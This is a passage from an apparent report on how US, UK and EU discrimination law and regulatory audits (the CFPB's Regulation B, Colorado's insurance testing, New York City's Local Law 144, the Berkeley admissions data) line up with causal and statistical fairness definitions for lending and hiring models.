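Commenters also argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models, where intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove. The CFPB answered that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain illegal, that liability for effects might burden AI developers, and that Congress had in any case made the choice. This leaves a gap for proxies that nobody intended. Tong and colleagues' image classifier leaked gender even though its designers had hoped to prevent that, and a credit model could learn a racial proxy in the same way.

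Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. Four organisations, including two companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that a model can "bake in" earlier discrimination through the information its developers use. They also note that bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in Congress in 1995 and 1997. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

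### Proxies and intention

The CFPB's phrase about intention closely follows guidance that the Justice Department issued on 29 July 2025 for organisations that receive federal money. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, appended the guidance to his memorandum *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination* (Vought, 2025), in which he instructs federal agencies to follow it. He also signed the 2026 credit rule as acting director of the CFPB.

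The guidance concerns neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. It gives two alternative tests for when these are a legal problem:

- The organisation selected them "because they correlate with, replicate, or are used as substitutes for" protected characteristics.
- The organisation applied them with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics.

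The first test may cover more cases than the second. Suppose a lender believes that members of group 1 default more often, so it looks for a permitted variable that identifies them and chooses neighbourhood. It has selected the variable because of its correlation with group membership. If the lender wanted only to avoid bad loans, it could try to argue that it did not intend to disadvantage anyone, although a court might well answer that refusing group 1 was its means of avoiding bad loans.

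Most of the guidance's examples involve attempts to help minorities. One is a scholarship for "underserved geographic areas" whose organisers chose the areas to raise the share of recipients from a particular racial group. Choosing the same areas for another reason could be lawful. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) likewise concludes that such criteria are not unlawful in themselves, and advises organisations to document their reasons for using them.

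None of the four definitions refers to the decision-maker's intent. Suppose two lenders both approve applicants with high incomes in neighbourhood 0 and exclude neighbourhood 1. The first excludes it because houses there flood and the owners then default, and the second does so to keep out group 1. Their programs are identical, so A has the same counterfactual effect in both, the same effect along each path and the same mutual information with the decision. Only the second lender clearly falls within comment 6(a)-2, but an auditor could not tell the two apart by testing their programs. The auditor would need evidence of intent from emails, meeting notes or the other variables that each lender considered and rejected.

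A bottleneck does not help much here. Its explanation might show that an applicant was refused because of her neighbourhood, but the legal question is why the lender decided to consider neighbourhood.

Knowing about an effect is also different from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislature almost certainly knew this. The Court upheld the law because the challenger had to show that the legislature acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it, and had not done so. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, so it does not directly govern lenders. But if courts read comment 6(a)-2 the same way, a lender could discover that its model had learned a proxy for race, keep the model because it was profitable,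 and still argue that it lacked the required intent.

Intention to harm matters when a criterion is neutral on its face, but explicit use of an attribute is usually enough to count as disparate treatment. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment under employment law whatever the company's motive.

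The intention standard also applies whichever group a choice favours, which may be a problem for lenders that test their models for disparities. Suppose our lender compares two rules, finds that dropping neighbourhood reduces the acceptance gap from 40 points to 20, and drops it for that reason. Neither rule takes A as an input, but the lender looked at A to choose between them. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their policies. The CFPB declined, partly because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

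Organisations that receive federal funds face a similar difficulty. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers these organisations. Lawyers at Pillsbury see a tension between this change and the July guidance, which recommended that organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

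### Disparate impact and business necessity

Other US statutes still allow disparate impact claims, so the same scoring rule may be lawful for a lender's car loans but unlawful for its mortgages. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, describes two remaining routes for borrowers. They can bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but that would not change the statute. For other loans, borrowers may be able to use state law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest over its use of default rates at applicants' colleges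 is an example of a state pursuing such a case.

In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A claim has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

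Business necessity works rather like an allowed path. The old comment on the effects test gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude women and minority applicants more often, but a lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. In our example, this would permit A's influence through income, but the lender would need a separate justification for neighbourhood.

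However, a path-specific analysis starts with the effects of A, while a disparate impact claim starts with the effects of the lender's practice. The northern rule, which approves applicants by region, satisfies the path-specific definition because religion does not affect where applicants live, but it approves one religious group far more often than the other. Because the rule produces this disparity, a court hearing a disparate impact claim could still require the lender to justify the rule.

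The legal test is therefore closer to the conditional version of the informational definition, which requires parity among people with the same legitimate factors. Which factors are legitimate depends on evidence about the business as well as moral judgment. If repayment depends only on income, the rule "approve if income is high" predicts it perfectly and has half the acceptance gap of the rule that adds neighbourhood, so using neighbourhood fails the test. If houses in neighbourhood 1 flood and their owners default, the lender has a reason to consider neighbourhood, but it might lose that defence if requiring flood insurance would protect its money just as well. A better model can also end a business necessity defence, even if nobody has changed their mind about which paths in a causal diagram should be allowed.

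Some alternatives that would reduce a disparity are themselves illegal. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race or sex. At least for employment tests, an employer therefore cannot use the group-specific thresholds that Nilforoshan and colleagues found to be efficient, and has to look for a different test instead.

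Colorado's 2024 AI Act combined both theories. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of AI. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" differences, a court would still have had to consult other discrimination laws to decide which differences counted. Colorado repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect.

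### Direct and indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

British and European law makes a similar distinction. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". Indirect discrimination means applying a general rule that puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Defendants can justify indirect discrimination, but they cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age or falls under one of a few specific exceptions.

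A decision can be direct sex discrimination even if it doesn't use the person's sex as an input. *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) concerned a married couple, both aged 61, who went to a public swimming pool. Mrs James got in free but Mr James had to pay 75p, because the council gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help people living on pensions, not to disadvantage men. The House of Lords still found direct discrimination, by three votes to two, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

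A computer at the entrance could have applied this policy with a single input, "pension age reached: yes or no". Sex would not have appeared on its list of inputs. But the input is itself defined by sex. If m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, the rule is

free entry if age ≥ 60 + 5m.

With age held at 61, changing m from 0 to 1 changes the decision. The legal test therefore resembles the condition d(0, x) = d(1, x), if we first replace any input defined in terms of the attribute with its definition.

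The case also shows a limit of the meaning condition for bottlenecks. An encoder that writes "pension age reached: no" for Mr James is accurate and leaks nothing, but someone still has to notice that pension age itself depends on sex.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has reached similar results for criteria inseparable from a protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire the candidate it considered most suitable because she was pregnant. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though all the candidates were women, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. An auditor could not have detected this discrimination by comparing acceptance rates for men and women, since there were no male candidates. In *WABE* (2021), a case about religious symbols at work, the court applied the same idea to criteria "inextricably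 linked" to a particular religion. A ban on large, conspicuous symbols can be direct discrimination if it singles out people whose religion requires a head covering.

Neighbourhood is usually an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. If ethnic origin had played no part, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The complainant, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, but the EU court held that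 the law protected her too because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

### When an algorithm discriminates directly

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. They reject what lawyers have often assumed, that biased algorithms fall under the law on indirect discrimination because developers usually remove protected characteristics from the input. If they are right, a company could not defend a system with one of these forms of bias by showing that it was accurate or profitable.

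One way this can happen follows from *James*. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. Nobody at Amazon had to intend this, but only women attend all-women's colleges, so penalising their graduates is hard to describe as neutral.

The argument also applies to criteria that a model constructs itself. Suppose the encoder in our lender's bottleneck writes "income: high" for applicants in group 0 and "high income" for those in group 1, and the deciding component refuses the second group. Word order now matches A exactly, so on this reasoning the refusals would be direct discrimination. If word order instead marks neighbourhood, which matches A only 80% of the time, the refusals would more naturally count as indirect discrimination, which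 the lender could try to justify. A slightly less accurate leak may therefore have quite different legal consequences, even though either leak could produce a large acceptance gap.

Direct discrimination in the UK can also arise from a decision-maker's state of mind. The House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that it is enough for race to have had a significant influence on the decision, even unconsciously. This test is difficult to apply to software, which has no conscious or unconscious reasons in the legal sense. It may apply more easily to the people who labelled the training data or acted on the software's recommendation.

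A claimant can prove indirect discrimination without explaining why a disparity exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants had failed a test required for promotion more often than others, and no one knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to find the reason, only to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test. As in US disparate impact law, the required causal link runs from the rule to the disadvantage, so a claimant does not need to prove that ethnicity caused anyone's low score.

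### Sex and the price of insurance

Insurance is a hard case because sex can predict risk. A 2004 EU directive provided that using sex to calculate premiums must not lead to differences in what individual men and women pay, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exceptions. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that they could continue indefinitely and so defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment, and it struck them down with effect from 21 December 2012.

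The US Supreme Court had reached a comparable result for workplace pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay about 15% more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The court accepted the statistics but held that Title VII protects individuals, many of whom do not live as long as the average for their sex.

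After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission published guidelines at the end of 2011 that allowed insurers to keep using factors correlated with sex, as long as these were true risk factors in their own right. A motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not vary premiums by the driver's height or weight. The ruling therefore did not require men and women to pay the same on average, and premiums can still reveal information about a customer's sex.

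"In its own right" can be read statistically, to mean that the factor must still predict risk among people of the same sex. If default in our lending population depends only on income, neighbourhood predicts default overall but not within either group, so it would fail this test.

In the red-car example, colour still predicts accidents within each group, so on this reading the insurer could use it, even though the group that likes red would overpay. If the groups were men and women, subtracting the influence of sex would make the premium fair by the counterfactual definition. But the insurer would then charge a man and a woman with the same taste in cars different premiums because of their sex, which the directive forbids.

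### Whom the law compares

Direct discrimination requires a comparison with someone else, real or hypothetical, whom lawyers call the comparator. Under the Equality Act, there must be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two people apart from the protected characteristic. US courts likewise look for people who are similarly situated. For most purposes, then, the legal comparison changes only the attribute and holds the person's qualifications and finances fixed, even if the attribute affected them.

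Our lender refused the woman in group 1 who has a low income and lives in neighbourhood 1. Her legal comparator is someone in group 0 who also has a low income and lives in that neighbourhood. The lender would have refused that person too, so her claim of direct discrimination fails. The counterfactual definition instead compares her with the person she would have been in group 0, who, with fixed luck, had a one-in-four chance of approval. None of the rules in this section gives an individual applicant a claim based on that comparison. Any remedy would be through disparate impact or indirect discrimination, where a court compares groups and the lender can defend its criteria.

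The legal comparison is close to a paired-edit test. The UK statute covers how the lender "would treat" others, so a claimant can rely on a hypothetical comparator. Running the lender's model again on an edited file is an unusually direct way to find out how the lender would have treated that comparator. UK law also protects people who are treated worse because someone wrongly believes they have a protected characteristic, which suits experiments that vary the cues in a file rather than the facts about a person.

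Someone still has to decide which circumstances to hold fixed. In *James*, the council could have argued that a man below pension age should be compared with a woman below pension age, who would also have had to pay. The majority compared him with a woman of his own age, 61, because a circumstance defined by sex cannot be held fixed when comparing the sexes.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to choose a comparator for a man whose employer fired him for being gay. One option was a lesbian colleague, whom the employer would also have fired. The other was a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The court chose the second and found discrimination because of sex. Both comparisons change only the employee's sex, but the first describes what stays the same as attraction to one's own sex, and the second describes it as attraction to men.

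Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to causal models also has some force here. Courts treat pension age and pregnancy as inseparable from sex, but income and choice of university department as separate circumstances that may differ between men and women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would count more of these differences as part of what sex is. A court that agreed would hold fewer circumstances fixed, so it would classify some cases as direct discrimination that now count as indirect.

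### The rules and the definitions

Some rules, including Colorado's testing rules for insurers, New York City's audit requirements for hiring software and draft European standards, specify a calculation. The rules discussed above describe a wrong and leave courts and regulators to decide what proves it. The table matches each of these rules discussed above with the nearest definition.

| Rule | Key words | Nearest definition | What a bottleneck could contribute as evidence |
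| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US credit scores: Regulation B, comment 2(p)-4 | No prohibited basis except age "may be used as a variable" | No direct input | Proof that the score does not use A, if the encoder has no access to A either |
| Neutral criteria in US credit: Regulation B, comment 6(a)-2 | "designed or applied with the intention" | None; closest to proxy use, with intention added | A list of the permitted concepts, but not the lender's reasons for choosing them |
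| Justice Department guidance on proxies | "selected because they correlate with" protected characteristics | None; depends on why someone chose the criterion | The same list, which the organisation could keep with a dated reason for each concept |
| US disparate impact in housing, employment and some state laws | A disparity without "business necessity" | No statistical information, among people with the same justified factors | An upper limit on the acceptance gap, and a list of factors to justify one by one if nothing leaks |
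| UK and EU direct discrimination | "because of a protected characteristic" | No direct input, after replacing any input defined by A with its definition | A place to look for concepts or hidden signals that match A exactly |
| UK and EU indirect discrimination | "particular disadvantage", unless proportionate | No statistical information, among people with the same justified factors | The same as for disparate impact |
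| EU insurance premiums after *Test-Achats* | Sex must not lead to differences in individual premiums | No direct input | Proof that the premium does not use sex, and a list of factors to test separately among men and among women |

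## What auditors test in records of past decisions

A paired-edit test requires access to the model. An auditor without that access has to work from records, usually a table with one row for each past applicant that lists the decision and some facts from the application form. Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a detailed test for such records, and New York City has had a simpler one in force since 2023.

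### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado's 2021 law *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes) covers outside data such as credit scores, social media habits and location. The law defines unfair discrimination to include using data that correlate with race, sex or another listed attribute, if this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses. This is close to the conditional version of the informational definition, because it accepts a gap between groups only as far as differences in risk explain it.

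The legislature left the method of testing to the insurance commissioner. In September 2023 the regulator released a draft for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. For approvals, the procedure is:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and location.
2. Fit a regression that predicts approval from estimated race. It may control for five other factors: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
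3. Check whether the approval rate of Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants differs from that of White applicants. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant or is below five percentage points.
4. Otherwise, fit two more regressions that contain every variable the insurer uses. Include estimated race in only one of them.
5. Compare the weight of each outside-data variable in the two regressions. If there is "any difference", the variable is unfairly discriminatory and the insurer has to fix the problem.

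A parallel test for premiums leads to the same comparison of weights if a group's rate is at least 5% above the average.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The statute does not require insurers to ask about race, so the draft prescribes a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for first name and location. For each racial group r,

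P(r | surname, first name, location) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(location | r),

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula assumes that a person's surname, first name and location are unrelated once we know their race.

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups. Suppose also that the share of the country's Black population living in the applicant's district is three times the share of its White population living there. This triples the odds that the applicant is Black from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. An insurer could then classify the applicant as Black, or count them as two-thirds Black and one-third White. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned in its comments on the draft that this choice, and the choice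 of census data, could change the result of the test.

The law firm Debevoise's note *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) also objects that the method introduces a significant error rate. These errors can make the measured gap between groups too small or too large. Suppose an auditor of our lender doesn't know anyone's group and assumes that everyone in neighbourhood 0 belongs to group 0 and everyone in neighbourhood 1 to group 1, which is right for 80% of applicants. Under the rule "approve if income is high", the auditor would find approval rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20. Under the rule "approve if income is high and N = 0", the rates would be 56% and zero, a gap of 56 points instead of the true 40. The second estimate is too large because the lender's rule and the auditor's guess both rely on neighbourhood.

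### The approval gap

The first regression measures demographic parity among applicants with the same values of the five controls, so a gap caused by any other factor still counts. Income is not one of the five, although the draft recognises it elsewhere as a traditional underwriting factor. Our lender's income rule, with its 20-point gap, would therefore trigger the second stage. The Academy also asked why health history was missing. A life insurer that often refuses people with heart disease could have a large gap simply because the disease is more common in one group.

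The requirement of statistical significance also makes the test stricter for large insurers than for small ones. If an insurer has 200 applicants, split equally between two groups, and approves about half of them, the observed gap would have to be about 14 points to be significant. With 20,000, a gap of 1.4 points would be enough, so the result would depend on the five-point threshold. The Academy raised this problem and asked the regulator how insurers with too few applicants from some groups should run the test.

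### Comparing weights with and without race

The second stage relies on a standard result about regression. When a model leaves out a variable that matters, the variables that remain absorb part of its effect. In linear regression, the result for a permitted variable X is

weight of X without A = weight of X with A + γδ.

Here γ is the weight of A when the model includes it, and δ is the weight of X in a regression that predicts A from the permitted variables.

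Suppose that 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 repay their loans, for reasons the lender can't observe and regardless of where they live. A model that predicts repayment from group and neighbourhood gives group a weight of −0.2 and neighbourhood a weight of zero. Members of group 1 make up 80% of neighbourhood 1 and 20% of neighbourhood 0, a difference (δ) of 0.6. If the model leaves out group, the weight of neighbourhood therefore becomes 0 + (−0.2 × 0.6) = −0.12. The predicted repayment rate is now 12 percentage points lower for people in neighbourhood 1, only because neighbourhood stands in for group. Adding group back to the model reveals this, because the weight of neighbourhood returns to zero.

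However, the draft applies this comparison to an insurer's approvals, not to repayment or deaths. If an automated rule does not take A as an input, its decisions depend only on its other inputs. In a suitable regression that contains all of those inputs, A's weight γ is therefore zero, and adding A changes no other weight, however well one of the inputs predicts A.

For example, in a linear regression of decisions made by our lender's rule "approve if income is high and N = 0", high income has a weight of +0.5 and living in neighbourhood 1 has a weight of −0.5. When we add A, it gets a weight of exactly zero and the other two weights stay the same. The comparison would not flag neighbourhood as a proxy, although neighbourhood accounts for most of the 40-point gap. A real shift in the weights would suggest that A predicts the decisions in some way that the recorded inputs do not, perhaps because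 someone used A directly, an input is missing or the regression has the wrong form. The second stage is therefore closer to a test for direct use of A than to a test for proxies.

Those results describe the whole population. In a finite set of records, chance makes γ and δ slightly different from zero, so the weights nearly always shift. With 1,000 applicants drawn at random and the same lending rule, the weight of neighbourhood would typically shift by about one percentage point. Because the draft treats any difference as unfair discrimination, an insurer that reached this stage would almost certainly fail the test.

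The draft prescribes linear regression for premiums but logistic regression for approvals, which adds a further problem. Logistic regression models the odds of approval, and its weights can shift even when the added variable is unrelated to the others. Suppose that half of each group has a university degree and a lender approves applicants at these rates:

| | No degree | Degree | Effect of a degree on the odds |
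| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0 | 50% | 90% | × 9 |
| Group 1 | 10% | 50% | × 9 |
| Both groups together | 30% | 70% | × 5.4 |

A degree multiplies the odds of approval by 9 if the regression includes the group and by 5.4 if it does not. Degrees are equally common in both groups, so they carry no information about A. Under the draft, the degree variable would still count as unfairly discriminatory, although the problem is that the lender favours group 0 directly. In a linear regression, a degree would add 40 percentage points to the probability of approval whether or not the regression included the group.

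An auditor cannot use logistic regression to compare weights for our lender's neighbourhood rule. The rule has no exceptions, so larger weights always fit the decisions better and no set fits best.

The Academy told Colorado's regulator that adding variables to a regression often changes the weights of those already in it. It offered to help set a threshold for the size of the change but did not recommend one. A threshold would deal with small chance shifts, but the comparison would still miss proxies like our lender's use of neighbourhood.

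### What Colorado requires now

By June 2026, Colorado had still not adopted either the regulator's draft of a quantitative test or the life insurers' trade association's, and it had no other such test in force. The association presented its draft in June 2024 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*).

The Colorado Division of Insurance amended Regulation 10-1-1, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, in August 2025. The amended version took effect on 15 October 2025 and extended life insurers' existing duties to insurers of private cars and health plans. Insurers that use outside data must have board oversight, monitor their models, review their arrangements every year and keep a version-controlled inventory of data sources and models. Their procedures must be designed to find unfair discrimination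 by race, and insurers must correct any that is "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division".

Because no such requirements exist, the regulator has had to waive part of its own rule. Section 5.A.11 requires insurers to document their quantitative testing. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing this testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but said that later reports should include it. The regulator reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers all three kinds of insurer and lasts until the regulator adopts a test for each. Colorado therefore requires insurers to look for racial discrimination without specifying which calculation would establish it.

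Debevoise points out that the final amendment also left out two proposals from a December 2024 draft. One would have made insurers evaluate outside data for bias. The other would have required "a clear explanation of an adverse decision", including how the insurer used outside data or a model to reach it. Insurers must instead give people the information they need to take meaningful action, which does not have to include everything that influenced the decision.

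### New York City and the draft European standard

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

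For our lender, the formula gives group 1 a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, under the income rule. The ratio falls to 8/48, or 0.17, when the lender also requires N = 0. It is exactly 1 under the top-up rule, which approves a third of the low earners in group 1, even though the lender uses A directly. New York's audits thus measure demographic parity and don't adjust for candidates' qualifications. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

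A ratio also gives less information than the two rates behind it. Selection rates of 60% and 40% have the same ratio as rates of 6% and 4%, but the gap is 20 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems with how the city handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

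The European standards bodies are preparing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU's AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft's scope includes bias in data and in model design, as well as any bias that the system's provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications. The companies that make and use a system therefore have some say in what counts as bias, and the scope does not commit them to any of the four definitions.

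European bodies had already adopted a technical report on bias from the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2023). Its measures include demographic parity and equalised odds (parity among people with the same outcome). An auditor can calculate both from records without a causal model, but a company that specified "no effect through neighbourhood" as its aim would need one.

### What the Berkeley records can and cannot settle

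The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate departments in autumn 1973, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. By New York's formula, the impact ratio for women would be 0.78. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no general pattern of discrimination against women.

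Most later work uses the six largest departments, whose figures come with the statistical software R:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 82% of 108 | 62% of 825 |
| B | 68% of 25 | 63% of 560 |
| C | 34% of 593 | 37% of 325 |
| D | 35% of 375 | 33% of 417 |
| E | 24% of 393 | 28% of 191 |
| F | 7% of 341 | 6% of 373 |
| All six | 30% of 1,835 | 45% of 2,691 |

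Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four departments.

If department choice is an allowed path, auditors test whether sex also had a direct effect on admission. If no unrecorded factor influenced both an applicant's choice of department and the decision, we can estimate the natural direct effect by applying each department's admission rate for men to the women who applied there. At those rates, the six departments would have admitted 555 women instead of 557, so the estimated average direct effect is almost zero.

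Differences between departments cancel out in this average. Department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men, a gap too large to attribute to chance, while departments C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates. An auditor who reported only the average direct effect would miss the advantage for women in department A.

William Kruskal, another statistician, objected to the assumption about unrecorded factors. He gave an applicant's state of residence as an example of a hidden factor. Applicants' strength could also go unrecorded. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong men and 40% of weak men, but only 60% of strong women and 20% of weak women. If half of its male applicants are strong, it admits 60% of the men. If only strong women apply, it admits 60% of the women too. The recorded admission rates are equal, although every woman had a chance of admission 20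 percentage points lower than that of an equally strong man.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* asks what the records can establish if such factors may exist. It continues to assume that nothing else causes both sex and the other variables. If sex had no direct effect, the following must hold for every department:

(highest share of either sex who applied there and got in) + (highest share of either sex who applied there and were turned down) ≤ 100%.

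Each share is a percentage of all applicants of that sex, including those who applied elsewhere. If sex has no direct effect, each person's background determines whether department C would admit or reject them. Men and women are assumed to have the same mix of backgrounds, so if everyone applied to C, it would admit the same percentage of each sex. The men who actually applied to C and got in make up at most that percentage of all men, and the women who applied and were rejected make up at most the remaining percentage of all women. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than 100%.

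In an analysis of the six departments, all of the million sets of probabilities drawn to fit the data satisfied the condition. The paper concludes that the data are not enough to determine whether sex had a direct effect, because at least one causal model without a direct effect fits them.

The test could not have found discrimination here. The highest total in the actual data is 32%, for department C. Even if that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its total would have been only 44%, and the other departments' totals would have been lower. No department can exceed 100% unless it attracts more than half of the applicants of at least one sex. The result shows how little these records can prove if any hidden factor is possible, and is not evidence that the university treated women fairly.

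The paper also considers three versions of the hypothesis: the diagram has no arrow from sex to admission, changing sex would not alter the admission rate in any department, and changing sex would not alter any individual's result. It proves that these different claims place the same restrictions on the records, so more records of this kind could not distinguish them.

If an auditor can rule out hidden common causes, a clear difference within a department refutes the claim that sex had no direct effect there. Equal rates still do not confirm the claim. Under the coin rule, for example, both groups have the same approval rate although every decision depends on A.

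### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

When records cannot identify an effect, an auditor may still be able to give a range for it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does this for the direct and indirect effects defined earlier and for a third component of the difference between groups, the spurious effect. This is the difference that would remain if everyone had the same value of the attribute, and it arises when the attribute and the decision have common causes. The northern rule, for instance, has only a spurious effect, of 40 points, because where people's grandparents lived influences both their religion and their own address.

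The method first uses an algorithm to infer possible causal diagrams from the data, and the researchers remove those that conflict with background knowledge. A second algorithm then draws thousands of causal models that fit both a remaining diagram and the data, and calculates the effects in each. The reported range covers the middle 95% of the results. It depends partly on the method's initial assumptions about which models are likely, so values outside it may also be compatible with the data.

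The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than other defendants. The estimated spurious effect was between 23 and 28 points, and the estimated direct and indirect effects were both zero.

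The method had to return those zeros because the diagram contains no causal route from race to the score. The spurious effect must therefore account for the entire observed gap, and its range reflects little more than sampling error. Elsewhere, the paper gives an example in which racially biased judges treat the same conduct more strictly, which adds to defendants' criminal records and raises their scores. A diagram that allowed this would have an indirect effect, and the conclusion that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race might no longer hold.

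For age, the diagram allowed all three effects, and the ranges were wide. If the score had treated defendants over 30 as though they were younger, their chance of a high score would have been 3 to 45 percentage points higher. The sign of this direct effect is fairly clear, but a regulator could not tell from the range whether it is trivial or very large.

The researchers argue that even a spurious effect should count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score. This is reasonable for someone concerned with disparities, but it departs from the path-specific definition, which covers only effects of the attribute. An auditor who takes this view would object to the northern rule.

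### What stored explanations would add

Suppose our lender uses a bottleneck and keeps every explanation, E, along with the version of the deciding component that used it. An auditor would then have all the information behind each decision, apart from any random choices. A hidden factor like the strength of a Berkeley application could affect a decision only by changing E. Colorado's amended regulation already requires insurers to track model versions, but it does not require them to record a model's input in each case.

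The auditor could also rerun the deciding component on edited explanations instead of estimating its behaviour by regression. Suppose the component's rule is "approve if income is high and N = 0", and E states both facts. If the auditor gave members of group 1 neighbourhood entries drawn at random from group 0, their approval rate would rise from 8% to 32%. This 24-point rise directly measures how much the component relies on neighbourhood, which Colorado's comparison of weights would have missed. Treating the rise as an effect of A would still require assumptions about what causes income and neighbourhood.

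An auditor could also use the explanations to test for leakage. As described earlier, a classifier that predicts A from E gives a lower limit on the gap that E permits, and counts from a fixed list of explanations give an upper limit. The auditor could then compare applicants whose tax returns show the same income. If their income entries still predict A, the entries contain information about A beyond income itself.

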